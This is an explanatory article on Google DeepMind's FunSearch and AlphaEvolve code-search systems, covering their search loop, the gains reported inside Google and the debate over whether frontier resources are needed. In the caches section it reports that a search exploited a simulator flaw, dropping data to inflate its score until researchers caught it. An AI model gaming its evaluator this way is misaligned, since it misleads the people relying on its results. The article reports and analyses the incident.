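# AlphaEvolve and FunSearch: do consequential AI-discovered optimizations need frontier resources?

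## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, that search for better algorithms. Each combines a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text and code that can write more of both) with an automatic test. The model rewrites a program, the test runs the new version and scores it, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for further rewrites. This method is called evolutionary code search.

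FunSearch appeared in December 2023 with new results in pure mathematics and on a classic packing problem. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 with a longer list of results. By then Google had used several programs AlphaEvolve had found. One recovers idle capacity in Google's data centers, and another shortened the training of Gemini, the family of language models AlphaEvolve uses. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026.

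Google had its own language models, plenty of hardware to run them and test what they wrote, and a worldwide fleet of machines on which a small saving adds up. How much the results depended on these resources is disputed, but the mechanics of the search show where each one is used.

### The search loop

A search begins with a person, who picks a problem whose solutions a computer can grade and writes two pieces of code, a seed program and an evaluator. The seed program is a working solution, often a very poor one. According to the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), it can consist of single-line functions that return a constant. The evaluator automatically runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores. These choices make up the problem formulation and determine what the search can find, because only a higher score from the evaluator counts as progress.

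Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain evolutionary code search through a network puzzle, in which the goal is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. An ordinary search starts from a random network and adds or deletes lines one at a time, keeping the changes that raise the score. An evolutionary code search instead modifies a short program that draws a network. The evaluator runs the program, checks the drawing for triangles and four-line loops, and returns the number of lines, less a penalty for any it finds.

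In each round, the system takes some high-scoring earlier programs from its program database and puts them in a prompt for the language model. FunSearch uses two programs per prompt because Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, found that two worked better than one, with diminishing returns beyond that. The prompt labels the weaker program version 0 and the stronger one version 1, then ends with only the heading of a version 2, so that the obvious continuation is a further improvement. AlphaEvolve's prompts are longer and include scores, instructions and any background the user supplies, up to whole research papers.

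The model answers with a candidate program or with a change to an existing one. (AlphaEvolve usually asks for blocks that quote a passage of the current code and give its replacement.) The evaluator then runs the result. In FunSearch a program that overruns its time or memory limit, or gives an invalid answer, drops out at this point; the others enter the database with their scores, and later rounds draw on them. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, and here it does little harm as long as the evaluator is sound, because a bad suggestion scores badly and the search moves on. Novikov and colleagues print the loop as a few lines of code. With the steps spelled out, it looks like this:

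```
database = [seed program and its scores]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick good but varied programs from database
    prompt = instructions + examples + parent
    change = language_model(prompt)
    child  = parent with the change applied
    scores = evaluator(child)
    if child ran and gave a valid answer:
        store child and scores in database
return the best program in database
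```

Most of the subtlety sits in the line that picks the programs. A system that always showed the model its current best program would soon collect small variations on one idea and get stuck. FunSearch guards against this with islands, separate populations that all start from the seed program and evolve apart. Every four hours it deletes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each of them from the best program of a randomly chosen survivor. Within an island it groups programs that earn identical scores on every test input, and it picks group $i$ with probability

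$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score, $n$ is the number of programs on the island, and $T_0$ and $N$ are constants. When $T$ is high the choice is nearly even across groups, and when it is low the top scorers dominate. $T$ falls as the island fills and jumps back to $T_0$ after every $N$ programs, so the search alternates between roaming and polishing. Inside the chosen group, shorter programs have better odds.

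AlphaEvolve's database draws on islands and an older algorithm, MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into the cells of a grid by chosen traits, such as length, and keeps the best candidate in each cell, even if candidates in other cells score higher. An unusual program can therefore survive long enough for the model to build on it. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's version only in these general terms.

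A call to a language model takes vastly more computation than adding a line to a network. Georgiev and colleagues argue that searching among programs is still worthwhile because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, so the search skips many irregular, mediocre objects. They also get more from each call with what they call search mode, in which the candidate program is itself a search routine with a fixed time (say 100 seconds) to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the model can then produce a program that tries millions of objects with little computation. Because much of the work moves from the model to the evaluator's machines, the number of model calls is a poor measure of the total computation.

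### FunSearch: one function in a fixed frame

FunSearch, short for searching in the function space, rewrites a single short function. The user writes the rest of the program, called the skeleton, which stays fixed. A skeleton limits what the search can find, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues got better results with one because the model works only on the critical part and has fewer chances to break the surrounding code.

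FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, which outside developers could also use over the internet. The researchers chose a fast model over a better but slower one, drew on the order of a million samples from it, and reported that the exact choice of model mattered little as long as it had been trained on enough code. A typical run used 15 samplers, which query the model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors, few enough to fit on five servers. In a December 2024 update to their blog post *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) add that the method no longer needs a specialised code model and can run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model.

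FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in an $n$-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, that has no three points on a line. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions, and in eight the search space has a size of around $3^{1600}$. FunSearch's skeleton builds a set greedily by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities, which initially returns a constant. In eight dimensions, one such function produced a set of 512 points, larger than any that mathematicians had found before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

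The team also worked on how fast cap sets grow. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, the capacity is $C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$, roughly the factor by which the largest set grows with each added dimension. The best lower bound on $C$ stood at 2.2180. A program from FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 by constructing an auxiliary object in 12 dimensions, which is used to combine small cap sets into large ones. The researchers read the program, noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four symmetric groups of three, and restricted the next search to objects with that kind of symmetry. This raised the bound to 2.2202, which accounts for about four fifths of the total gain. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the result the largest improvement in 20 years and add that it remains far from the known upper bound of 2.756.

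FunSearch's practical test was online bin packing, the task of putting items of various sizes, one by one as they arrive, into as few fixed-size bins as possible. The usual rules are first fit, which puts each item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that ranks the bins. Many of the resulting rules use the fullest bin with enough room only when the item fills it almost completely. Otherwise, they choose a bin with more space, which avoids small gaps that no later item will fill.

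Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured each rule's excess, the percentage of bins it used beyond a theoretical minimum. On the smallest of four standard benchmark sets, the evolved rule's excess was 5.30%, against 5.81% for best fit. On the largest, it was 2.47%, against 4.94%. They also tested items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a statistical pattern close to that of many real scheduling problems. With 100,000 such items, the evolved rule's excess was 0.03%, against 3.79% for best fit. Some of this lead comes from the search having tuned its rule to the same kind of items as those in the test, whereas best fit is a general rule.

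All of these problems suit the method. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a single isolated function for the model to rewrite. They considered theorem proving outside this scope because they saw no obvious way to give partial credit for an unfinished proof.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the loop and loosens most of these restrictions. Novikov and colleagues contrast the two systems point by point:

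| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | a single function | an entire file |
| Length of that code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Test of one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | can take hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands are enough |
| Models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | benefits from the strongest available |
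| Prompt | earlier programs only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

FunSearch typically needed millions of samples and AlphaEvolve thousands, but this comparison is not a controlled experiment. Google DeepMind changed the model, the prompts, the length of the code and the tests between the two systems, and each change may have contributed to the drop.

A search that uses fewer samples can still need a lot of compute. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 compute-hours testing one candidate, and at that rate a thousand candidates take 100,000 compute-hours. Users can reduce this by arranging the tests in a cascade, so that only programs that pass the small early tests go on to the larger ones. Users can also score programs on several measures, which the developers found often helps even when only one measure matters. They guess that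 programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, and that more varied examples lead the model to propose more varied programs.

In the 2025 work, AlphaEvolve used a mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash responds quickly, so the system can try more ideas in a given time. Pro is more capable and occasionally makes a better suggestion that advances the search. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes this as breadth from Flash and depth from Pro. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's odd ideas add variety. Novikov and colleagues counted their models among the state of the art in May 2025, but by late 2026 Google DeepMind was using Gemini 4 for work of this kind. The term "frontier model", meaning one of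 the most capable models available, therefore needs a date.

AlphaEvolve can change several parts of a program together, as its work on matrix multiplication shows. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 49 multiplications of individual numbers. Novikov and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from a standard numerical program for finding such methods. They scored each candidate program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how often it reached that number from different random starts. Over 15 successive changes, the language models rewrote the program's optimizer, its starting values, the error measure it tries to reduce and the ranges of its settings. The evolved program found a method that needs 48 multiplications and works for matrices of complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike Strassen's, they cannot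 be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. FunSearch could not make such coordinated changes because it was confined to one function.

On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It still needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out most questions that require laboratory experiments. Georgiev and colleagues later ran it on 67 problems and found that it sometimes performs poorly when the score does not improve smoothly as candidates get closer to a solution.

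The check need not involve running the candidate. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes a newer Google DeepMind project that looks for quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources. Ordinary computers cannot test the resulting circuits, and present quantum processors are too small to run them, so the company required a mathematical proof of every result in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), several teams of Gemini 4 agents worked on each problem, and only ideas that passed the Lean check entered a shared notebook. The company says the resources needed for one circuit for studying nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8, but its announcement mentions no independent evaluation.

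### The model, the search budget and the infrastructure

The loop is publicly known. Romera-Paredes and colleagues published code for FunSearch's components, and Georgiev and colleagues name three similar open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Google might still have an advantage in three resources that it can feed into the loop.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use three kinds of resources. The first is the model that writes the candidate programs. The second is the search budget, which consists of the inference budget for model calls and the evaluation compute for running and scoring the candidates. In AlphaEvolve, these two parts grow together because every candidate requires a model call and a fixed amount of testing time. The third is the infrastructure for testing programs under realistic conditions and deploying them where they produce savings.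 Google scored its data-center scheduling rule in a simulator that replayed records from its own fleet, then installed the rule across that fleet.

A consequential optimization needs the infrastructure because it must save a substantial amount of computing, money or time once someone deploys it. A 1% saving is worth a great deal to a company that trains very large models and almost nothing to a hobbyist. A mathematical record doesn't need the infrastructure, since anyone can check on a laptop that 512 points contain no line.

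On Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve's customers supply the seed program and the evaluator, while Google supplies the Gemini models and the search (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026). The evaluator runs on the customer's machines, which can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer (InfoQ, *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, 2026). Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States tested its candidates on its supercomputer Frontier. A laboratory at Old Dominion University used about 500 evaluations on a model of ageing, and the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks to speed up the training of one of its models. These accounts come from a sales announcement, so the reported gains deserve some caution, but they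 still show that organisations with very different means of testing can use Google's search. Since all of them use Gemini, their cases cannot show what a weaker model would have found.

Which resource matters most affects how regulators could limit AI self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make the next ones cheaper or more capable. AlphaEvolve is a small, real instance, since Gemini models wrote a program that shortened Gemini's training. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and put the feedback loop "on the order of months". If such gains require a frontier model, rules about who may use the strongest models, and for what, could hold them back. If they require very large search budgets, computing power would be the thing to monitor. If the infrastructure is decisive, good ideas might come from anywhere but be useful only at the few companies that train models on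 a huge scale, which are also the easiest to inspect. The difficult case for regulators is if a modest budget and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are enough. Limits on the leading laboratories' own searches would then do little, because outsiders could find many of the same improvements and publish them.

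## What AlphaEvolve changed inside Google

Novikov and colleagues report four engineering results on Google's own systems in their 2025 white paper. AlphaEvolve rewrote a function that helps assign jobs to machines, a rule for dividing up a large matrix multiplication, a circuit in an AI chip, and the compiled code for a step that nearly all language models share. Google put the job-assignment function and the matrix rule into production and built the circuit change into the design of a forthcoming chip. The white paper gives only test results for the compiled code.

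### The scheduling function

Google's data centers run on Borg, a system that decides which machine takes each incoming job. Every job needs some processors (CPUs) and some memory. A machine with no memory left can't accept another job even if half its CPUs are idle, and engineers call those idle CPUs stranded. Borg finds the machines that can run a job, then ranks them, partly with a function of four numbers: the CPUs and memory the job needs, and the CPUs and memory the machine has free. AlphaEvolve rewrote this function, starting from the version in production. The task is similar to the bin packing that FunSearch worked on, but with two resources to fit instead of one.

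The evaluator was Google's simulator of its own fleet. Since the function only ranks machines that Borg has already approved, a bad candidate could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it. The search ended with this:

```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
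                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Despite their names, the two "residuals" are the shares of the machine's free CPUs and free memory that the job would use. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB. On a machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, both shares are 0.5, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On a machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.125, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher. This makes sense because two such jobs would fill the first machine exactly, but on the second they would use every CPU and strand 48 GB of memory.

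The last two terms are a ratio and its inverse. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and it grows quickly as the shares drift apart. The first two terms favour emptier machines. A machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB free would score −2.5 for the same job and beat both others, while a machine that the job fills exactly would score −4. The function is therefore nearly the opposite of best fit, which prefers the fullest bin. It has no tuned constants, and an engineer could have written it by hand.

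Novikov and colleagues then tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production version again, and Google installed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but the white paper does not explain how Google made the measurement (for instance, whether some machines kept the old function for comparison) and gives no margin of error.

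The team also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and reward to do the ranking. They preferred AlphaEvolve's function because it performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do.

The white paper credits "an early version" of AlphaEvolve with finding the function but doesn't name the language models behind it. The announcement from Novikov and colleagues in May 2025 says the function had been in production for over a year. Google released its first Gemini 2.0 model in December 2024, so the search most likely used something older than the mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro described in the rest of the white paper. The result is therefore weak evidence that such gains need the best model available at the time, although nobody outside Google can tell how strong the earlier model was.

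### The tiling rule and the limits of a local gain

Training Gemini involves many matrix multiplications on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, each performed by a program called a kernel. A large multiplication has to run in pieces, called tiles, and their size determines how well the chip balances computation with data movement. The best size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory, the needs of neighbouring operations and details of the compiler. Engineers can use a program to try many sizes, but they must repeat the search whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research. Alternatively, they can write a rule that picks a size for any shape, but this takes a lot of expert time.

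AlphaEvolve evolved a tiling rule for one important matrix multiplication kernel. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs with each candidate rule. Realistic test cases came from matrix shapes collected automatically from the kernel's users. The team used half of the shapes to guide the search and the other half to test whether the rule worked more generally. A tiling rule changes only how the chip divides the work, so it doesn't affect the result of the multiplication.

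Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved rule sped up the kernel by 23% on average compared with the experts' rule, and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. They do not say whether the 23% comes from the held-out shapes. The search probably saved engineering time, but the amount is only roughly known. It took days and replaced several months of work according to the white paper, or weeks of work according to the announcement.

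The two published percentages are enough to estimate how much of Gemini's training time this kernel took. If the kernel took a share $f$ of the total, and its own running time fell by a fraction $d$, then training time fell by

$$f \times d = 0.01.$$

A "23% speedup" can mean two things. If the kernel needs 23% less time, then $d = 0.23$ and $f = 0.01/0.23 \approx 4.3\%$. If it does 1.23 times as much work per second, then $d = 1 - 1/1.23 \approx 0.187$ and $f \approx 5.3\%$. So the kernel took about 4–5% of training time. But the 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which widens the range for $f$ to about 2–8%. The estimate also assumes that each second saved in the kernel shortens training by a second, which may not be true when a chip does several things at once.

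This is why a large speedup of one kernel shortened training only slightly. Even if the kernel took no time at all, training would be only 4–5% shorter, a limit given by Amdahl's law. A second 23% speedup of the same kernel would save less than the first, about 0.8% of the original training time. To shorten training by 10% with speedups of this size, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up kernels that together take up around half of training time (43% or 53%, depending on how the 23% is read). Most of the next few percent would therefore have to come from other parts of the training code, each with its own evaluator and already optimized to a different degree.

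### The chip circuit

AlphaEvolve also worked on an already highly optimized circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers describe such circuits in Verilog, a hardware language, and spend months rewriting the descriptions to reduce chip area and power. AlphaEvolve searched for a version that would use less of both without changing what the circuit computes, and it found a simple rewrite that removes some unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers confirmed that the new circuit is correct, and Google integrated the change into an upcoming chip.

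Of the four results, this one has the least demonstrated benefit. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved, and they note that synthesis tools, which later turn Verilog into a network of connected logic gates, found the same improvement independently. So the finished chip would probably have had the saving without AlphaEvolve, but AlphaEvolve made the change earlier and in code that the designers themselves work on.

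### The attention code

Attention is the step where a language model computes how relevant each piece of its input is to the others. Google's software runs it with a kernel called FlashAttention, plus some code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. A compiler called XLA translates this code, in stages, into instructions for a particular chip. The intermediate stages are meant for debugging, and people don't normally edit them.

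AlphaEvolve edited them directly, for one configuration of a heavily used model that answers users' requests on GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI systems run on. The evaluator timed the code and compared each candidate's output with the original code's on random inputs, which can catch many errors but can't prove that there are none. Human experts then checked that the final version is correct for every possible input.

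The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster, and the surrounding code 15% faster. (The announcement says "up to" 32.5% for the kernel, so that figure may be a best case.) The combined speedup must be between 15% and 32%, but the white paper doesn't give it, or the share of the model's running time that the two parts account for. Without that share, the saving on a whole request can't be calculated as it was for the tiling rule. Novikov and colleagues don't mention deploying the code either, only its potential for existing compilers.

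### What Google added in 2026

On 7 May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a progress report on Google DeepMind's website, *AlphaEvolve: How our Gemini-powered coding agent is scaling impact across fields*. It lists further gains on Google's own systems, describing each in a sentence or two without explaining the method. Two of them, on processor caches and on compilers, match research papers from earlier in the year, in which the gains look more modest.

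#### Processor caches

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data a processor is likely to need again. When it is full, a replacement policy decides what to discard. According to the progress report, AlphaEvolve helped find better policies in two days, where people had needed months. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the same work, a joint project of Google and the University of California, Berkeley. The team had AlphaEvolve write policies for ChampSim, a public processor simulator, and scored them by how many instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. The workloads were 11 public recordings of programs running in Google's data centers.

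With the policy from the two-day run, the processor completed 8.2% more instructions per cycle than with a simple standard policy, which discards whatever has gone unused longest. The best earlier policy improved on the standard one by 2.9%, and the difference is the paper's headline gain of 5.3%. Those figures are for a processor that also prefetches, or loads data likely to be needed soon. Without prefetching, the two improvements were 6.1% and 3.0%, so the gain was closer to 3%. The final test used longer stretches of the same 11 recordings that had guided the search, so it can't show how the policy would perform on other programs.

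Part of the gain probably comes from how little anyone had worked on these recordings. Researchers have mostly competed on SPEC, an older set of test programs. AlphaEvolve started from Mockingjay, the best policy for SPEC, but Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than the simple standard policy on Google's recordings. On SPEC, AlphaEvolve needed 18 days to gain 0.9%.

The comparison with months of human work is also less certain than it looks. Gupta and colleagues estimated that designing a policy for these workloads by hand "would require" months of effort. In the progress report, this estimate became a statement that such work "previously required" months. For SPEC, the researchers did ask the designers of earlier policies how long development had taken, and from the answers estimated that AlphaEvolve was 3–5 times faster.

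All of this happened in simulation, and neither publication mentions a chip that uses the new policies. The search also exploited a flaw in the simulator. One early policy seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%, but it did so by dropping some data on its way to main memory, which saved the simulated processor a lot of work. ChampSim has a check against this, but the compiler removes it in the simulator's fast mode. The researchers found the problem and discarded the result. They also had to check by hand that the final policies could work as real hardware.

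#### Compilers

According to the progress report, AlphaEvolve provided ideas for compiler strategies that made software take up nearly 9% less storage. The figure very likely comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov et al., 2026), which reports an average reduction of 8.79% from work on function inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copies usually make a program longer, but if only one place calls a function, the compiler can copy it there and delete the original, which makes the program shorter.

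AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, that decides whether to replace each function call with a copy of the function's code. The seed rule never made the replacement. For each candidate, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler, compiled one of Google's internal search programs and measured the size of the result. LLVM checks separately whether a copy is allowed, so a poor rule could make the program larger than necessary but not incorrect. With a second program to tune the numerical settings, the search beat LLVM's own rule by more than 5% in about five hours. The evolved rule is 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's.

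Chen and colleagues then tried the rule on more than ten other Google programs, and the 8.79% figure comes from those tests. That figure is relative to LLVM's standard rule, but Google already had a neural network, trained about two years earlier, that made the same programs 8.52% smaller. The evolved rule shrinks programs by only about 0.3% more than that network does. The more practical advantage may be that the new rule is ordinary code, which engineers can read and maintain without building a neural network into the compiler.

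Other compiler searches gained less. One aimed to make a large program faster rather than smaller. It beat LLVM's rule by 0.61%, and only after restarting from the best rule of an earlier search. Another evolved a rule for which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. The resulting rule gave every value the same priority and came within 0.15% of LLVM's elaborate handwritten rule but did not beat it.

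The 9% saving is in the size of program files. InfoQ (2026) reports it as a 9% cut in "storage footprint" straight after a figure for Google's Spanner database, which makes it sound as if the database's contents take up less room.

#### Spanner, chips and a quantum processor

Spanner is the database behind many of Google's services. It first writes new data to small sorted files, and a background process called compaction later merges them into larger ones. Because each merge writes the data again, the system writes more than its users asked it to. The ratio is the write amplification:

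$$\text{write amplification} = \frac{\text{data written to storage}}{\text{data in the original requests}}.$$

According to the progress report, AlphaEvolve refined the rules for compaction and reduced this ratio by 20%. If Spanner had been writing 10 bytes for every byte a user sent, it would now write 8. Less compaction can mean slower reads or more space taken up by outdated data, and the report gives no figures for either. It also doesn't specify the period or the databases for which Google measured the 20%, so the overall value of the change is hard to judge.

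Google now uses AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, says it proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that was built directly into the chip. This is probably a different circuit from the 2025 rewrite, which simply removed bits. There is no published figure for what the new circuit saves. AlphaEvolve also suggested circuits for simulating molecules on Willow, Google's quantum processor, with a tenth of the error of Google's earlier, conventionally optimized ones.

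### Which figures outsiders have checked

All the figures above come from Google or from teams that include its employees. Researchers from Berkeley and Cornell University co-authored the cache and compiler papers, so they are not independent reviewers. News coverage adds little independent confirmation. InfoQ, for example, attributes the Spanner and storage figures to Google's announcement.

How much an outsider could check varies a great deal:

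| Result | Where Google measured it | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling function: 0.7% of fleet recovered | its live fleet | the function, on their own workloads |
| Tiling rule: 23% on the kernel, 1% on training | its TPUs and Gemini's training | neither figure |
| Attention code: 32% and 15% | GPUs, one model configuration | neither figure |
| Cache policy: 5.3% | simulation | the set-up, since simulator and recordings are public |
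| Inlining rule: 8.79% smaller programs | its own programs | the rule, on other programs |
| Spanner: 20% less write amplification | not stated | nothing |

Outsiders can't check a company's fleet-wide average the way they can check a mathematical record. Google also has a commercial reason to present these numbers well, because it sells AlphaEvolve to cloud customers. But it has run the scheduling function on its whole fleet for more than a year, which it probably wouldn't do if the function didn't help. The 0.7% therefore seems fairly safe as a rough figure, and so does the 1% for training, where Google also put the new rule into production. There is much less evidence for the Spanner figure.

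The closest thing to an outside endorsement concerns one of Google's models, DeepConsensus, rather than its infrastructure. DeepConsensus corrects errors in DNA sequencing data, and according to the progress report, AlphaEvolve's changes to it cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Aaron Wenger, a senior director at PacBio, which makes sequencing instruments, says in the report that the new version makes the company's instruments meaningfully more accurate, but he doesn't give a figure of his own.

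## Three views on which resources mattered

Google had strong models, a large search budget and its own infrastructure, so nobody can tell from AlphaEvolve's results alone which of them mattered most. Researchers who build and study these systems lean towards three explanations. Google DeepMind's team stresses the strength of the models. The developers of several open-source systems think a well-organised search can make up for a cheap model or a small budget. A group that compared such systems with much simpler ones gives most of the credit to how people set up the problem.

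### Frontier resources made the difference

The case for frontier resources starts from FunSearch's limits. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve could tackle important problems that "were not amenable to FunSearch" because it extended FunSearch to whole codebases, several scores at once, and frontier models with richer prompts.

The AlphaEvolve paper also claims that the model matters. AlphaEvolve can run with any language model, but the paper reports that it performs "increasingly better as the underlying LLM improves". The model has to take in what earlier programs did and propose varied ways to improve on them. That is probably much harder in a long file than in one short function, because a change in one part of a long file often requires a matching change elsewhere.

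A stronger model also makes a large amount of evaluation compute more useful. The search needs fewer samples, so it can run a long, compute-heavy test on each one, such as training a machine learning model and measuring how well it works.

Finally, the developer of a frontier model can use the gains to train its successor. Novikov and colleagues suggest distillation, which here means training Google's next models on what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help. They think this would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. Google can do this because it trains Gemini, but a customer who pays for access to someone else's model usually can't.

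Novikov and colleagues don't go on to conclude, about AI governance, that consequential self-improvement will stay inside a few rich laboratories, and their evidence isn't enough to establish this. Only one of the three extensions they list concerns the model, so AlphaEvolve's lead over FunSearch doesn't show how much worse AlphaEvolve would have done with a weaker model.

The conclusion also depends on what it means to need a frontier model. A problem might require a fixed level of ability, such as that of Gemini 2.0 Pro. Other developers, including those who release open-weight models, would reach that level later, so the leading laboratories would have only a head start. Alternatively, each stronger model might keep finding improvements that weaker ones miss, even on problems the weaker ones have already worked on. The laboratories' advantage would then last as long as their lead in models.

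### A cheap search can do the same work

Within a week of AlphaEvolve's announcement, Asankhaya Sharma released an open-source imitation, OpenEvolve. In *OpenEvolve* (2025), an article on the model- and code-sharing site Hugging Face, Sharma wrote that the project aimed to bring AlphaEvolve's capabilities to the wider research community. Other open systems followed. Their developers all want to make this kind of search more widely available, but they give different reasons for thinking it will work.

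#### A cheap model and many attempts

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim. In *CodeEvolve*, they argue that open-weight models, if "properly orchestrated", are a transparent and cost-effective alternative to closed commercial models. In a June 2026 talk, Assumpção (2026) added the commercial motive of making businesses less dependent on suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Towards Open Evolutionary Agents*, from the company Dria, also reports that open models rivalled closed ones in Dria's experiments with OpenEvolve.

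The idea is that the model only has to make a small improvement now and then, rather than solve the problem in one go. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *ThetaEvolve* that a model is extremely unlikely to write the final, advanced program directly, so the search has to break the task into a series of small gains.

A simple calculation shows how much a search gains by keeping each successful change. Suppose a good program differs from the seed program by $k$ changes that must be made in order, and each call to the model produces the next change with probability $p$. The model would make all the changes in one answer with probability $p^k$, but a search that keeps every success needs only about $k/p$ calls. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program took 15 changes. If $p$ were 1 in 100, the search would need about 1,500 calls, while single answers would take about $10^{30}$ attempts.

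If each call costs $c$ and each test of a candidate costs $e$, the search costs about

$$\frac{k}{p}\,(c + e).$$

A weaker model might make a useful change a tenth as often as a stronger one but cost a fiftieth as much per call. It would then need ten times as many calls and tests to make as many useful changes. Overall, it would cost a fifth as much if testing is almost free, but about ten times as much if a test costs far more than a call. So the case for cheap models is strongest for problems with fast evaluators, which include many of the mathematical ones.

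The calculation assumes that each change raises the score by itself and that the weaker model proposes every necessary change at least occasionally. If the model practically never proposes one of them, the search gets stuck, however little each call costs. Much of the disagreement with the frontier argument is therefore about whether valuable problems require such changes.

Assumpção and colleagues try to get more out of each model call by organising the search well. Their system, CodeEvolve, shows the model the program to improve and a few of its ancestors, so that the model can see how it developed. It also includes two or three "inspiration" programs whose ideas the model can borrow. CodeEvolve uses some calls to rewrite the instructions, and makes more of these exploratory calls when progress stalls. Assumpção and colleagues say that their contribution is the combination, since most of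 the parts already existed.

The CodeEvolve paper acknowledges that a large search still costs a non-trivial amount and that its comparison with AlphaEvolve relies on scores Google published. CodeEvolve also fell well short of AlphaEvolve on two problems from mathematical analysis, and the paper suggests that a stronger model might help there. This is partly what one would expect if frontier resources matter.

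#### Training the model during the search

Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington and Microsoft, object to the "mindset" that small open models can't help improve the best-known results. They see this mindset behind the usual choice of closed frontier models. Their system, ThetaEvolve, uses a single open-weight model, which had 8 billion parameters in the main runs.

They also point out that AlphaEvolve's database improves during a search but its model doesn't. ThetaEvolve can train the model during the search with reinforcement learning. It uses each candidate program's score as a reward, making rewrites like the successful ones more likely. The model could learn to earn rewards by returning the best program it had seen, so ThetaEvolve gives a negative score to any candidate that duplicates a program already in the database.

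This kind of training requires access to the model's parameters, which gives people using an open-weight model an advantage over people who can only send prompts to a stronger one. Google has the same access to Gemini, so the advantage is only over Google's customers.

ThetaEvolve supports the case for small models better than the case for small amounts of computing. Wang and colleagues write that scaling up computing during the search is essential with any system, and some of their runs generated about 300,000 programs.

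#### Fewer, better-chosen samples

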